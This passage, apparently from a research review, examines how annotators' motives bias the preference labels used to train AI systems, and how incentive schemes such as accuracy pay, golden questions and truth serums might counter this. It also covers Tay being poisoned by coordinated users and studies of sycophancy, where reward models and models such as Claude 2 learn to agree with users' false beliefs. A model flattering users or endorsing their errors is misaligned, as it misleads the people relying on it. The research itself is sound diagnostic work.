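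Self-interest doesn't explain these results very well, even though someone who may receive another person's payoff has a reason to care about its size. When both the future pair and the swap were in play, only a tenth of a dictator's expected earnings depended on what the receiver got. A dictator who cared only about money would have made the selfish choice in 80% of rounds, but the students did so in 59%. With a swap but no future pair, a quarter of a dictator's expected earnings depended on the receiver's payoff. Someone who cared only about money would then have chosen selfishly in 70% of rounds, and the students did so in 64%. Self-interest alone would therefore have led to more selfish choices when a future pair was involved, but the students made fewer. Klockmann and colleagues think people started to consider the future pair once they had to imagine themselves in either role.

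The evidence for this last difference is fairly weak. The gap between 64% and 59% was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08). The larger gap on conflicting choices was (p = 0.04), but only at the 10% level after correcting for the number of tests. The drop from 73% to 59% is much better supported, although only 30 to 34 dictators played under each set of rules.

Knowing that other people would meet the AI was enough to change participants' behavior in Treiman's second experiment, but not in the Frankfurt study. These results don't directly contradict each other, because every dictator in Frankfurt knew that she was training an algorithm, so the study had no comparison group to show the effect of training by itself. The choices also differed, since Treiman's participants could turn down an insulting offer, while the Frankfurt dictators had to give up an advantage. But the amount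 of money at stake may matter most. Participants in Frankfurt took home about €13 on average, while turning down an offer cost Treiman's participants a few cents. Perhaps many people want AI to be fair as long as they don't have to pay much for it.

### One annotator among thousands

The dictators had far more influence over their algorithm than an annotator has over a chatbot. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions counted in training. When influence was spread over more people, participants showed less concern for others, and the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions. The researchers report that changes in incentives cannot explain this. They think participants felt less responsible and used the size of the dataset as an excuse.

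A simple calculation suggests that large projects should also weaken an annotator's wish to steer the system. If a chatbot that takes her side is worth £100 to her, and her labels raise the chance of getting one by one in ten thousand, steering is worth a penny to her. A bonus for every label favouring one company does not shrink as the project grows, and neither does the satisfaction of backing her own side. In large projects, developers should therefore probably worry more about these private rewards than about individual annotators' plans to change the system.

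The calculation fails if people act together, because no single person then needs much influence. Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations with users. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours because users were deliberately training it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic (Treiman et al., 2023).

### Assigning annotators a side

An experiment on forensic experts is closer to annotation than the training games, which don't involve judging a text, or the ultimatum game, where a refusal isn't a wrong answer. Murrie and colleagues (2013) led experts to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence, then had them score the same offenders for risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The side that hires an expert says little about how dangerous an offender is, so this effect is harder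 to explain as sensible inference than the effect of a party name. The experts may have read the files in the light of their client's case, or adjusted their scores to please the client. Their professional training did not prevent the effect, which is a reason to be careful about telling expert annotators which company they are working for.

An experimenter could do something similar with preference labels and remove even the little information that an assigned side carries:

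1. Collect pairs of chatbot answers and plant factual errors in some of them, favouring neither side of any dispute.
2. For each pair, flip a coin on the annotator's screen to mark one answer as hers. She earns a bonus if that answer wins.
3. Tell one group that the majority vote of five annotators, including her, decides which answer wins and which answer a chatbot learns from.
4. Tell another group that experts have already chosen the winner and that nobody will use the annotators' labels for training.

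Using a coin flip to decide which answer to mark is important because the mark then gives no information about quality, unlike a company's name or a bonus that the company has chosen to offer. It also makes the result easy to interpret without knowing which answers are better. Over many pairs, the marked answers are as good as the unmarked ones and suit the annotators' values and tastes equally well. If the marks have no influence, annotators will therefore choose marked answers about half the time, even if they are careless or have strong political views.

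An annotator whose labels are not used gains nothing by misreporting, so if she still favours her marked answers, the hope of a bonus has probably affected how she read them. An annotator whose labels are used has the same hope and also a reason to lie. Suppose annotators choose the marked answer 55% of the time when their labels are not used and 63% of the time when they are. In log-odds, hope alone adds 0.20, and the ability to influence the outcome adds another 0.33, which would be the strategic signal to the trainer. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 590 labels in each group if all the labels are independent. The required number is higher in practice because each annotator would supply many labels.

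The earlier studies suggest some precautions. Both groups should see the same screens, so that one doesn't feel more closely watched than the other. The groups should consist of different people, in case habits carry over. The number of voters should be small, and annotators should know it, because people who would send a strategic signal in a small vote might not do so in a vote among thousands.

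People who know that nobody will use their labels may also stop trying. They would then care less about being right, so the same bonus would sway them more, which could make a strategic signal look smaller than it is. A further group with no marks or bonuses, in which half the labels count and half don't, would show whether annotators catch fewer planted errors when their work won't be used. Paying for correct answers would raise effort again, but it would also change the annotators' incentives.

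### A changed belief or a signal

Whether a vote counts is one clue to what the annotator is doing. Another is what she noticed. After she has labelled a pair, the experimenter can ask her to point out any factual errors in both answers and assure her that this won't affect the bonus. The possible reasons for favouring a marked answer lead to different results:

| Reason for favouring the marked answer | If her label counts | If her label goes nowhere | Errors in the marked answer |
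|---|---|---|---|
| She sincerely thinks it is better | Favours it | Favours it | Overlooks some |
| She wants to influence the result | Favours it | Does not favour it | Reports them |
| She is loyal to that side | Favours it | Favours it | Reports them |

Loyalty here means expressive responding, or answering to show support for a side rather than to report a belief. Annotators might do this for a party or an employer, but they are unlikely to do it for a side assigned by coin flip. Asking annotators whether an answer contains an error is less reliable than comparing groups, because an annotator who has just chosen an answer may not want to admit that it contains a mistake. Asking her before she chooses avoids this but makes her read more carefully than she otherwise would.

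Varying when the coin is flipped provides a check that doesn't depend on the annotator's honesty. Borrowing Little and Nunnari's design, an experimenter could flip the coin and mark an answer either before the annotator reads the pair or after she has read it and can no longer see the text. Both groups have the same reason to misreport, but only the group that knew about the mark while reading could have read selectively. If both groups favour their marked answers equally, biased reading is probably not the cause, but biased memory could be, since people can reweigh what they remember.

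These categories may not stay separate for long. Participants in the 2024 experiments who kept up their changed behaviour may have started it as a signal and continued it out of habit. Similarly, an annotator who chooses answers strategically for months could come to believe in her choices, a change that an hour-long experiment would miss.

A small bonus assigned by coin flip also creates a fairly weak stake. If only wishes that touch a person's identity bias her judgment, the experiment could find no bias even among annotators who favour their own party on every contested item. Experimenters cannot randomly assign people a party or a landlord's income, and ordinary users who rate answers to their own prompts also already have a stake. An assigned role might come closer to these stakes. Annotators could all read the same arguments for both sides of the rent-cap debate, then spend ten minutes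 using them to defend one side before they label. The exercise would still give them practice in finding reasons for that side, and some of those reasons may be good.

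## Paying annotators for accuracy

An experimenter can also pay annotators for correct answers. This leaves an annotator's stake unchanged, but the annotator forgoes money if acting on it leads to a wrong answer. Survey researchers have used this method for two decades to study what people say about political facts, and developers could use it wherever a label can be checked.

### When a bonus changes the answer

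Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) model the choice between answering correctly and backing one's own side in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Suppose an annotator has to say which of two answers, A or B, correctly reports a study of rent caps, and she wants A to win. Without a bonus, being right is worth 10 cents to her and backing A is worth 15 cents. If the developer offers 20 cents for a correct choice, being right is worth 30 cents in total.

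If she thinks there is a 10% chance that A is correct, choosing A is worth 10% of 30 cents plus the 15 cents of pleasure, or 18 cents. Choosing B is worth 90% of 30 cents, or 27 cents, so she chooses B. Without the bonus, A would have been worth 16 cents and B only 9. The result changes if she is less sure:

| Her chance that A is correct | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B | Her choice | Smallest bonus that would make her choose B |
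|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 cents | 27 cents | B | About 9 cents |
| 40% | 27 cents | 18 cents | A | About 65 cents |
| 50% | 30 cents | 15 cents | A | None is large enough |

In general, if p is her chance that A is correct, h is what being right is worth to her anyway, I is the bonus and c is the pleasure of backing A, she chooses B when

(h + I) × (1 − 2p) > c

At p = 50%, the left side is zero whatever the bonus. She expects to earn the same from either answer, so she may as well choose A, which she enjoys backing. A gap between two groups that remains when annotators are paid for accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the groups sincerely disagree, because people who know they don't know the answer will still favour their own side.

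Bullock and colleagues' remedy is to offer a smaller but certain payment for "don't know". That payment has to be high when there are only two possible answers, since a guess is right half the time. It can be much lower when there are many.

### The first experiments

Bullock and colleagues tried both kinds of payment on questions such as how unemployment had changed under a president. They scored every response from 0, the most Republican, to 1, the most Democratic. In a 2008 experiment, 419 Democrats and Republicans had 20 seconds to answer each question. For about half of them, each correct answer earned an entry, worth roughly 17 cents, in a draw for a $200 gift card. The gap between the parties was 11.8% of the scale without the prize and 5.3% with it, a fall of 55%.

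A second experiment, in 2012, used 795 partisans from an online job site. The gap was 14.5% of the scale in the group that received flat pay and 5.8%, or 60% lower, in the group that earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group also earned money for correct answers, but could choose "don't know" for between a fifth and a third of that amount. Its gap was 2.8%, about 80% lower than the flat-pay group's.

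The 80% figure partly reflects how the researchers scored "don't know" responses, which made up 48% of responses in the third group. They placed these at the same point on the scale for both parties, so they counted as perfect agreement. If people had chosen "don't know" at random, this rule alone would have cut the gap from 5.8% to about 3.0%, which is nearly all of the extra fall. Those who still gave an answer were apparently about as partisan as before. Bullock and colleagues believe that many who took the certain payment for "don't know" would otherwise have favored their party without knowing the answer. They may be right, but someone with a weak, honest hunch would also have taken the payment.

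Accuracy pay also weakened the link between people's answers and how they intended to vote. In the 2008 experiment, answers that were one standard deviation more Democratic were associated with a 22-point higher chance of intending to vote for Obama without accuracy pay, and a 13-point higher chance with it. The part of an answer that pay removes seems to carry little information about unemployment but a good deal about which party the person supports.

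Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, report similar results from national surveys in 2004 and 2008 that offered $1 or $2 for each correct answer about the economy. They measured bias as the share of errors that favored a person's own party minus the share that went against it. This bias was 11.5 percentage points without pay and 6.1 with it. In 2008 they tried an unpaid appeal, which told people that accurate answers were really important to the research. Bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 with pay and 3.4 with the appeal.

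The appeal hardly changed how often people were right, which was about a third of the time either way, but it made their mistakes less one-sided. That would still help a developer who pools many labels, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

Two other results suggest where pay is likely to fail. Pay made no difference to people who knew little about politics, as the payoff calculation would predict. The effect of pay and appeals also fell by about half when the questions mentioned President Bush by name, although that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, paying for accuracy may help least on the items that provoke strong partisan feeling.

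### Headlines and forecasts

Judging news headlines is more like annotation than remembering statistics is. In four experiments that began in late 2020, 3,364 Americans said whether headlines were accurate. Half of the 16 headlines in the first experiment were false, and half suited Democrats while the other half suited Republicans. Some participants could earn up to $1 for agreeing with non-partisan fact-checkers.

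In that first experiment, pay raised the average number of correct judgments only from 10.4 to 11.0, but it cut partisan bias by 31%. A participant's bias was the number of headlines she believed that favored her side, minus the number she believed that favored the other. Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that favored the other side. Participants believed 38% of these without pay and 52% with it. Pay had no detectable effect on belief in false headlines, even across all four experiments combined. If annotators respond the same way, a bonus will mostly make them judge good answers they dislike more fairly, with little effect on how they judge bad answers they like.

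In the second experiment, some participants earned money by predicting which headlines members of their own party would like before they judged accuracy. The researchers scored everyone on the number of true headlines they believed minus the number of false ones. The average was 2.0 with no pay, 3.0 with accuracy pay, 1.8 with prediction pay, and 2.4 with both. The drop from 2.0 to 1.8 could be chance, but adding prediction pay to accuracy pay removed more than half of the benefit of accuracy pay, and that reduction is statistically significant. Developers may create the same conflict if they reward annotators for predicting what users will like and then ask them which answer is more accurate.

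It is less clear what readers are responding to when they favour a headline. In *The Role of Source, Headline and Expressive Responding in Political News Evaluation*, Jakesch, Koren and colleagues (2019) asked whether people trust outlets on their own side because they respect the outlet or just because they like what it claims. Jakesch, Naaman and Macy (2022) also found signs that people's judgments of news are more partisan than their underlying perceptions. In the third of the four headline experiments, the effect of pay looked somewhat smaller when the outlet's name was missing, but the study was too small to settle the question.

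Nobody can look up the answer to a forecast. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025, half of whom had also taken the first survey. Each time, they asked people to predict inflation over the coming year. Some were promised a fixed $4 a year later, while others could receive up to $10, depending on how close their forecast came.

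Without accuracy pay, Republicans expected average inflation of 7.3% while a Democrat was president, and Democrats expected 2.1%. After the presidency changed hands, Democrats expected 14.9% and Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6%. With accuracy pay, Democrats in this later period expected 6.3% and Republicans expected prices to fall by 0.6%. Rholes and Wabitsch also measured how far one party's forecasts would have to move, on average, for their distribution to match the other party's. Accuracy pay reduced this distance by 75% before the election and 66% after it.

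The gap between the median forecasts fell by less, 38%. In March 2025, the median Democrat expected 5.0% inflation without accuracy pay and 4.0% with it, while the median Republican expected 1.8% without it and 2.0% with it. Much of the larger fall came from extreme forecasts, and people who carelessly enter extreme numbers can also push two samples apart, whatever their politics. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the original disagreement to cheap talk, meaning answers that people give because they lose nothing by being wrong, and suggest that the rest is motivated belief. Some of the rest could equally be honest disagreement about how a new president's policies would affect prices.

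### Why the average effect is smaller

Across 44 American studies with about 71,000 participants, including the early ones, the gap between the parties averages about 19% of the scale in control groups. Treatments meant to reduce expressive responding lower it to about 14%, a fall of about a quarter, compared with falls of 55% and 60% in Bullock's experiments.

Part of the reason is that the average includes methods weaker than paying for correct answers. Requests and pledges to answer honestly cut the gap by only about 2 points of the scale, and one indirect questioning method had no effect. Payment cut it by about a third.

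Most of the remaining difference comes from expressing the effect as a percentage. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap by about 6 points of the scale in the average study and by 6.5 points in Bullock's 2008 experiment. These absolute effects are nearly the same, but the 2008 percentage was larger because that experiment started from a smaller gap. Its average also covered only the questions on which the unpaid group had shown a statistically significant party gap. Chance had probably exaggerated some of those gaps, so they would have looked smaller in a second group even without pay.

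The effect of these treatments varied less between people than theory implies. Both leading explanations of expressive responding imply that it is more common among strong partisans and the highly educated, but the pooled data don't clearly show either pattern. However, bias fell only about a third as much among Black participants as among white ones. The effect of accuracy pay that a developer measures in one pool of annotators may therefore not apply to another.

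### Misreporting or fairer reading

As the tenant and landlord example showed, paying annotators for accuracy can shrink a gap because they stop misreporting or because they read more fairly. The second is a reduction in congenial inference, but the labels look the same in both cases.

Bullock's payoff calculation covers only misreporting, since it treats the annotator's beliefs as fixed. Prior and colleagues allow for both misreporting and changes in belief. They also suggest that many partisans may treat factual questions as opinion questions unless something prompts them not to. A bonus for correct answers shows people that the question has a correct answer. If that is why bonuses work, clearer instructions could achieve much of the same effect at no extra cost, as could asking separately whether the person agrees with the text.

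The evidence on payment size fits this third account fairly well. If people were weighing money against the pleasure of partisan answers, larger payments should lead more of them to give up those answers. In Bullock's second experiment, 10 cents per correct answer cut the gap by 56% and $1 cut it by 80%, but the difference was only marginally significant. The one other experiment that varied the amount found no convincing effect. In two of three experiments that compared money directly with an unpaid request, money worked no better.

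Some people do misreport their beliefs. After the 2017 presidential inauguration, Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. They are unlikely to have reasoned their way to that answer. But few preference labels are so easy to get right, so we can't infer from this result how much annotators misreport on harder items.

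There are two better ways to separate the explanations. Peterson and Iyengar let participants choose which information to consult before answering. Pay reduced partisan differences in the answers without changing what people chose to read, which points towards misreporting. Khanna and Sood mentioned the payment only after people had read the question. A developer collecting preference labels could similarly announce the bonus once the annotator can no longer see the two answers, like the late coin flip in the previous section. This works only once per annotator, because she will expect a bonus on the next pair.

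### Looking things up and guessing what the payer wants

Paying for accuracy can also shrink the gap between parties without affecting anyone's motives. If a quarter of the people in each party look up the answer and report it, the average gap falls by a quarter, even if everyone else is as partisan as before. A drop of that size would match the average effect across the 44 studies.

Researchers discourage participants from looking up answers by setting short time limits, and check for it with questions that almost nobody could answer unaided. In Bullock and colleagues' first experiment, one such question asked when Bangladesh became independent. The paid group did no better on these questions than the unpaid group, so looking up answers probably doesn't explain that experiment's result. Developers have less reason to prevent it, because they usually want annotators to check facts. But if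 they allow it, they can't attribute the whole fall in the gap to fewer motivated labels.

The other risk is that people report what they think the payer believes. Participants in the headline experiments knew that fact-checkers would decide which answers were correct, so someone who distrusted fact-checkers could have earned more by imitating them. This probably wasn't the main reason pay changed people's answers, since an unpaid appeal to accuracy also raised belief in true headlines that suited the other side, from 35% to 44%. Pay raised it to 49%. The risk may be greater in annotation work, because annotators see many items and can learn the preferences of whoever checks their work. If the checkers lean one way, paying for accuracy will push annotators' answers the same way. Questions that name an agreed standard, such as an official statistic, reduce this risk.

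### Known-answer items in AI feedback

Developers can't check every preference label, but they can mix in a few items whose answers they already know and pay annotators according to their accuracy on those. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these "golden questions" should have nearly certain answers and look like the other items. They find these questions by picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident.

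In one experiment, 90 online workers each saw nine pairs of chatbot answers to risky requests and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and workers who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. The golden questions looked like the rest for 45 workers, while the other 45 saw an added sentence in each one that told them which answer to select.

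Workers who passed the disguised checks chose the expected answer on 92% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81% for those who failed. With the obvious checks, the figures were 90% and 83%. Liu and colleagues conclude that disguised checks are better at identifying careful workers. That is plausible, but the gap was only 4 points larger with the disguised checks, and with so few workers the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points. All 90 workers were eligible for the bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

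Their theory suggests that such checks are less effective than a simple statistical calculation would imply. If an annotator's effort were fixed, the risk of misjudging her would fall exponentially as the number of golden questions, n, increased. But an annotator who knows she is very likely to pass can reduce her effort until she only just passes. Liu and colleagues prove that the developer's loss from not being able to observe effort then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 golden questions to 100 reduces that loss by a little more than half.

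The experiment doesn't address the harder question of whether known-answer questions can curb motivated judgments on contested topics, because the other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers. As the log-odds calculation showed earlier, motives change clear choices least. A motive strong enough to turn an even chance into 73% would lower an annotator's chance of getting a known-answer question right only from 98% to 95%, so she would usually pass both checks and collect the bonus. If all the known-answer questions concern topics she doesn't care about, they will not detect her motive at all.

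The checks would have to come from the contested topic. A developer could plant factual errors in some answers about rent caps, equally often on each side, and tell annotators that a tenth of the pairs, without saying which, carry a $1 bonus for catching the error. The expected bonus would then be 10 cents per pair. That would change the choice of the annotator in the earlier table who is 90% sure that her side's answer is wrong, but not the choice of the one who is 60% sure. The bonus would also encourage accuracy only in judgments of fact, and annotators might leave out their values because reporting them earns nothing.

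Choosing golden questions by a reward model's confidence adds a risk on contested topics. If earlier annotators shared a bias, the model may be confident in an answer because it learned that bias. The developer would then be paying new annotators to repeat it. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts screen the selected items, which would help if the experts don't share the bias.

### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the answer

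Many preference labels have no correct answer, so annotators can't be paid for matching one. For these cases, economists have designed payments based on how people's answers compare with one another. The payments can't simply reward agreement, because that would give anyone with a minority opinion a reason to hide it.

Prelec (2004) proposed a solution in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. There is a separate reward for accurate predictions. In a large group, the score for an answer is

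log(actual share choosing it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Honesty pays because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who finds A better will expect A to be more popular than people who find B better expect it to be. From her point of view, the others are underestimating A, so A looks likely to be surprisingly common.

For example, suppose everyone knows that the share of annotators who find A better is either 60% or 20%, and thinks these equally likely before reading. An annotator who reads the pair and finds A better now thinks the 60% case has a 75% chance, and predicts that 50% will choose A. One who finds B better predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are:

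| Answer | If 60% find A better | If 20% find A better |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| B | −0.34 | +0.24 |

An annotator who finds A better can expect 0.11 from choosing A and −0.19 from choosing B. One who finds B better can expect −0.28 from choosing A and 0.05 from choosing B, so each does best by telling the truth. Prelec proves that this holds even for people who believe they are in the minority.

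*Peer prediction* needs only one answer from each person, but its operator must know how opinions are distributed. It treats each annotator's label as a forecast of another annotator's label and pays for the forecast's accuracy. With the same numbers, choosing A counts as forecasting a 50% chance that a randomly chosen peer chooses A, and choosing B counts as forecasting a 33% chance of that. One suitable scale pays 41 cents for choosing A, whatever the peer chose. Choosing B earns 69 cents if the peer also chose B and nothing otherwise. An annotator who finds A better expects about 35 cents from choosing B, while one who finds B better expects about 46 cents, so each expects to earn more by choosing the option she finds better.

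Some evidence suggests that people respond to such payments. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items did not exist. Paying people according to their truth serum scores made them more truthful. But someone who falsely claims to know a brand is knowingly misreporting and usually has little at stake, so an annotator with a strong stake might need much more money.

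Both methods reward people for reporting their opinions, however they formed them. If tenants sincerely overrate answers in favour of rent caps, the truth serum pays them to report those ratings. It can even reward a group for lying together. Suppose that 40 of 100 annotators honestly prefer A, including 12 of the 30 tenants, and that everyone predicts A's share will be 40%. If the other 18 tenants lie and choose A too, its share rises to 58%, making it more common than predicted. Everyone who chose A then scores log(58/40), or 0.37, while annotators who honestly chose B score −0.36.

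Peer prediction fails in a similar way. An annotator who expects her peer to choose A out of loyalty will earn 41 cents by choosing A and nothing by choosing B, whatever she thinks of the answers. The method can fail even without a shared motive, because if all the annotators choose B without reading, each earns 69 cents, which is more than honest work pays.

The predictions offer some protection against a lean that everyone knows about. Overcoming Bias' blog post *Surprising Popularity* says that researchers have also used answers that are more common than people predicted as a guide to the truth, and that they could do so on almost any topic because nobody has to learn the truth later. If annotators expect loyal tenants to push A's share to 65%, and it reaches only 58%, then B is more common than predicted. A developer could therefore learn something by asking annotators to predict one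 another's labels, but this would not help with a lean that annotators share without noticing, since their predictions would be wrong in the same way.

### Training that gives no reason to lie

An annotator who wants to change the AI may value that more than any bonus a developer would pay. Strategyproof training instead tries to remove her reason to lie by changing how the labels are combined. However, with k annotators, it can deliver as little as 1/k of the best available average benefit.

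Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this by treating each annotator as a voter and each system that training could produce as a candidate. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory then implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two systems.

A method that always follows one annotator can serve everyone else badly. Suppose there are five annotators, and the method always follows the first. System X is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other four, while system Y is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to each of the others. The method picks X, for an average benefit of 0.2, when Y would have given 0.998. A method that can only choose between two fixed systems also fails when neither is worth much to anyone. Collecting more labels does not help in either case, because the loss comes from the rule for combining them.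 A developer who wants the best average result must therefore leave some room for manipulation, since guaranteeing honest labels may produce a system that serves people badly.

The trade-off is less severe under an extra assumption. Suppose the only question is how warm a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and five annotators want 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. If the developer uses the average, 4.6, the annotator who wants 7 can raise it to 5.2 by claiming to want 10. The same false claim would leave the median at 5.

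Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to many features at once. They estimate how much each annotator values each feature and take the median for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, they choose the system that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. An annotator can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as each person labels more pairs. With enough annotators and enough labels from each, the result approaches the best average outcome. They assume that training can set every feature independently of the others, within some range. That seems doubtful for chatbots, because adding caveats, for instance, also makes an answer longer.

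The median also protects only against annotators who misstate what they want. If three of the five sincerely overrate warm answers because they like what those answers say about rent caps, they have no reason to lie, and the median rating will be one of theirs.

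## Evidence from preference datasets and rating systems in use

Developers have to plan coin flips, bonuses and repeated items before labeling begins. If they already have a large set of labels, they can still use the prompts to look for signs of motivated judgment, because a prompt often reveals what the user believes. If annotators tend to choose answers that endorse that belief even when it is false, something besides accuracy is influencing their labels.

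### Answers that agree with the user

AI systems often agree with users or flatter them when they shouldn't, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, to find out whether human labels encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. Then they fitted a model that predicts the annotator's choice from a weighted sum of these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

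Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Training can amplify an effect of this size. A 56 to 44 split gives a score gap of 0.24, which, by the formula used earlier for shared bias, multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 11 at the ideal end point of training if β is 0.1.

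During reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what the user liked, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, such repetition became rarer. Agreement with the user is only one of the things that raise an answer's score, so its effect depends on the other qualities of the competing answers.

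Agreeing with a user is also often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They studied HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers; and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers. In many pairs, both answers endorsed the claim equally. In the rest, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

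Part of that preference comes from cases where the user was correct. On valid factual claims, annotators chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did a separate count of answers that agreed when they should have objected. Chosen answers did this about 2 points more often than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and hardly more often in Community Alignment. The exact figures depend on the AI judge, since the main one classified 42% of answers as agreeing inappropriately and two others classified 31% or 32% that way. With all three judges, the results showed that annotators slightly preferred agreement overall.

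Even a rater who prefers a reply that endorses a false claim can be making an honest mistake. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of replies to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. One reply explained why the user was wrong, and the other endorsed the misconception. For each misconception, the researchers chose the most convincing endorsement they could from 4,096 attempts. The workers were not the users and could not look anything up. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had little reason to want a stranger's mistake confirmed, so most of those who chose the endorsement had probably been fooled.

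### An average over mixed pairs

Counting how often agreeing answers win is a poor guide to what a reward model will learn. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, propose a statistic that follows the training formula more closely. For a prompt with a false premise, pair agreeing answers with correcting ones, and let P be the chance that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. The statistic is

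B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

The average covers all such mixed pairs, weighted by how often the untrained chatbot would write each answer. A positive B means annotators favour agreement on balance.

Suppose a user writes that a study found rent caps harmless to construction, when the study found the opposite. Here are three invented pairs:

| Agreeing answer | Correcting answer | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds |
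|---|---|---|---|
| Short and warm | Curt | 75% | 1.10 |
| Short and warm | Long and dry | 75% | 1.10 |
| Invents a quotation from the study | Clear and polite | 5% | −2.94 |

B, the average of the last column, is −0.25. The agreeing answer wins two of the three pairs and 52% of all votes, but it loses the last pair by such a wide margin that the reward model would score correcting answers higher on average. If the agreeing answer had won 30% of the votes in that pair, B would be 0.45 and the reward model would score agreeing answers higher.

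Shapira and colleagues prove that B has the same sign as the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers, provided the Bradley–Terry formula describes annotators' choices exactly. If the gap is positive, a little optimisation makes agreement more common. They derive a penalty on agreement that would prevent this. Heavy optimisation is less predictable, because a few answers with extreme scores can dominate. If a chatbot already corrects the user nearly always, optimisation has little agreement to amplify.

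B is hard to estimate from real labels because most pairs have only a few, and if all five annotators prefer the same answer, the observed log-odds are infinite. Shapira and colleagues instead measured the scores that public reward models gave to answers. They took factual questions and added either a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

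For each prompt, several answers were sampled and the one with the highest reward score was kept. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and rarer on the others. This supports the theory, but reward scores were used both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers, so a very different result would have been surprising.

None of these measurements came from people. A reward model may favour a wrong answer because its annotators liked agreement, because they didn't know the facts, or because the model itself lacks that knowledge.

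### Who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might reward agreement with a falsehood. An annotator may want an answer that supports the user or saves them embarrassment, even if she doesn't share their belief. Or she may share the belief and favour the answer that matches it. If shared belief is the reason, the preference should be strongest among people who label answers to their own prompts, since the user's belief is then their own. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that own-prompt labelling produces more sycophantic systems than labelling by independent annotators, but they do not test this.

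For diagnosing motives, "agreeing with oneself" needs splitting further. An annotator who sincerely believes the false claim will think the correction is wrong, which is an honest mistake. Another may suspect that the correction is right and dislike it for that reason. These explanations predict different labels if researchers vary both who wrote the prompt and what the annotator believes:

| Annotator | Wants to support the user | Sincerely holds the belief | Dislikes being corrected |
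|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the claim and wrote the prompt | Pull towards agreement | Pull towards agreement | Pull towards agreement |
| Believes the claim, but someone else wrote the prompt | Pull towards agreement | Pull towards agreement | Weaker pull |
| Doubts the claim, and someone else wrote the prompt | Pull towards agreement | Pull towards correction | No pull |

To compare the top two rows fairly, a researcher could find out which false claims each person believes, then randomly select some for that person to turn into prompts and present the rest in prompts written by other people. If people favour agreement more on their own prompts, belief in the claims can't fully explain the difference. A desire for support still could, if people want it more for themselves than for strangers.

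There appears to be no direct test of the conjecture yet. The closest evidence comes from comparing datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who vote on answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement more than Community Alignment's annotators did, especially on invalid moral claims. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions, countries and the number of answers shown. HH-RLHF further complicates the comparison, because its annotators chose as if they were the user, yet showed only a small preference for agreement on invalid moral claims.

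The Chatbot Arena votes are slight evidence that users favour agreement because they dislike being corrected. On contested claims, the margin in favour of agreement was 19 points when the user sounded closed to disagreement and 6 when the user sounded ambivalent. The difference was smaller in HH-RLHF and reversed in Community Alignment. However, people who sound closed to disagreement may just be surer of what they believe.

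### Rating advice about one's own conflict

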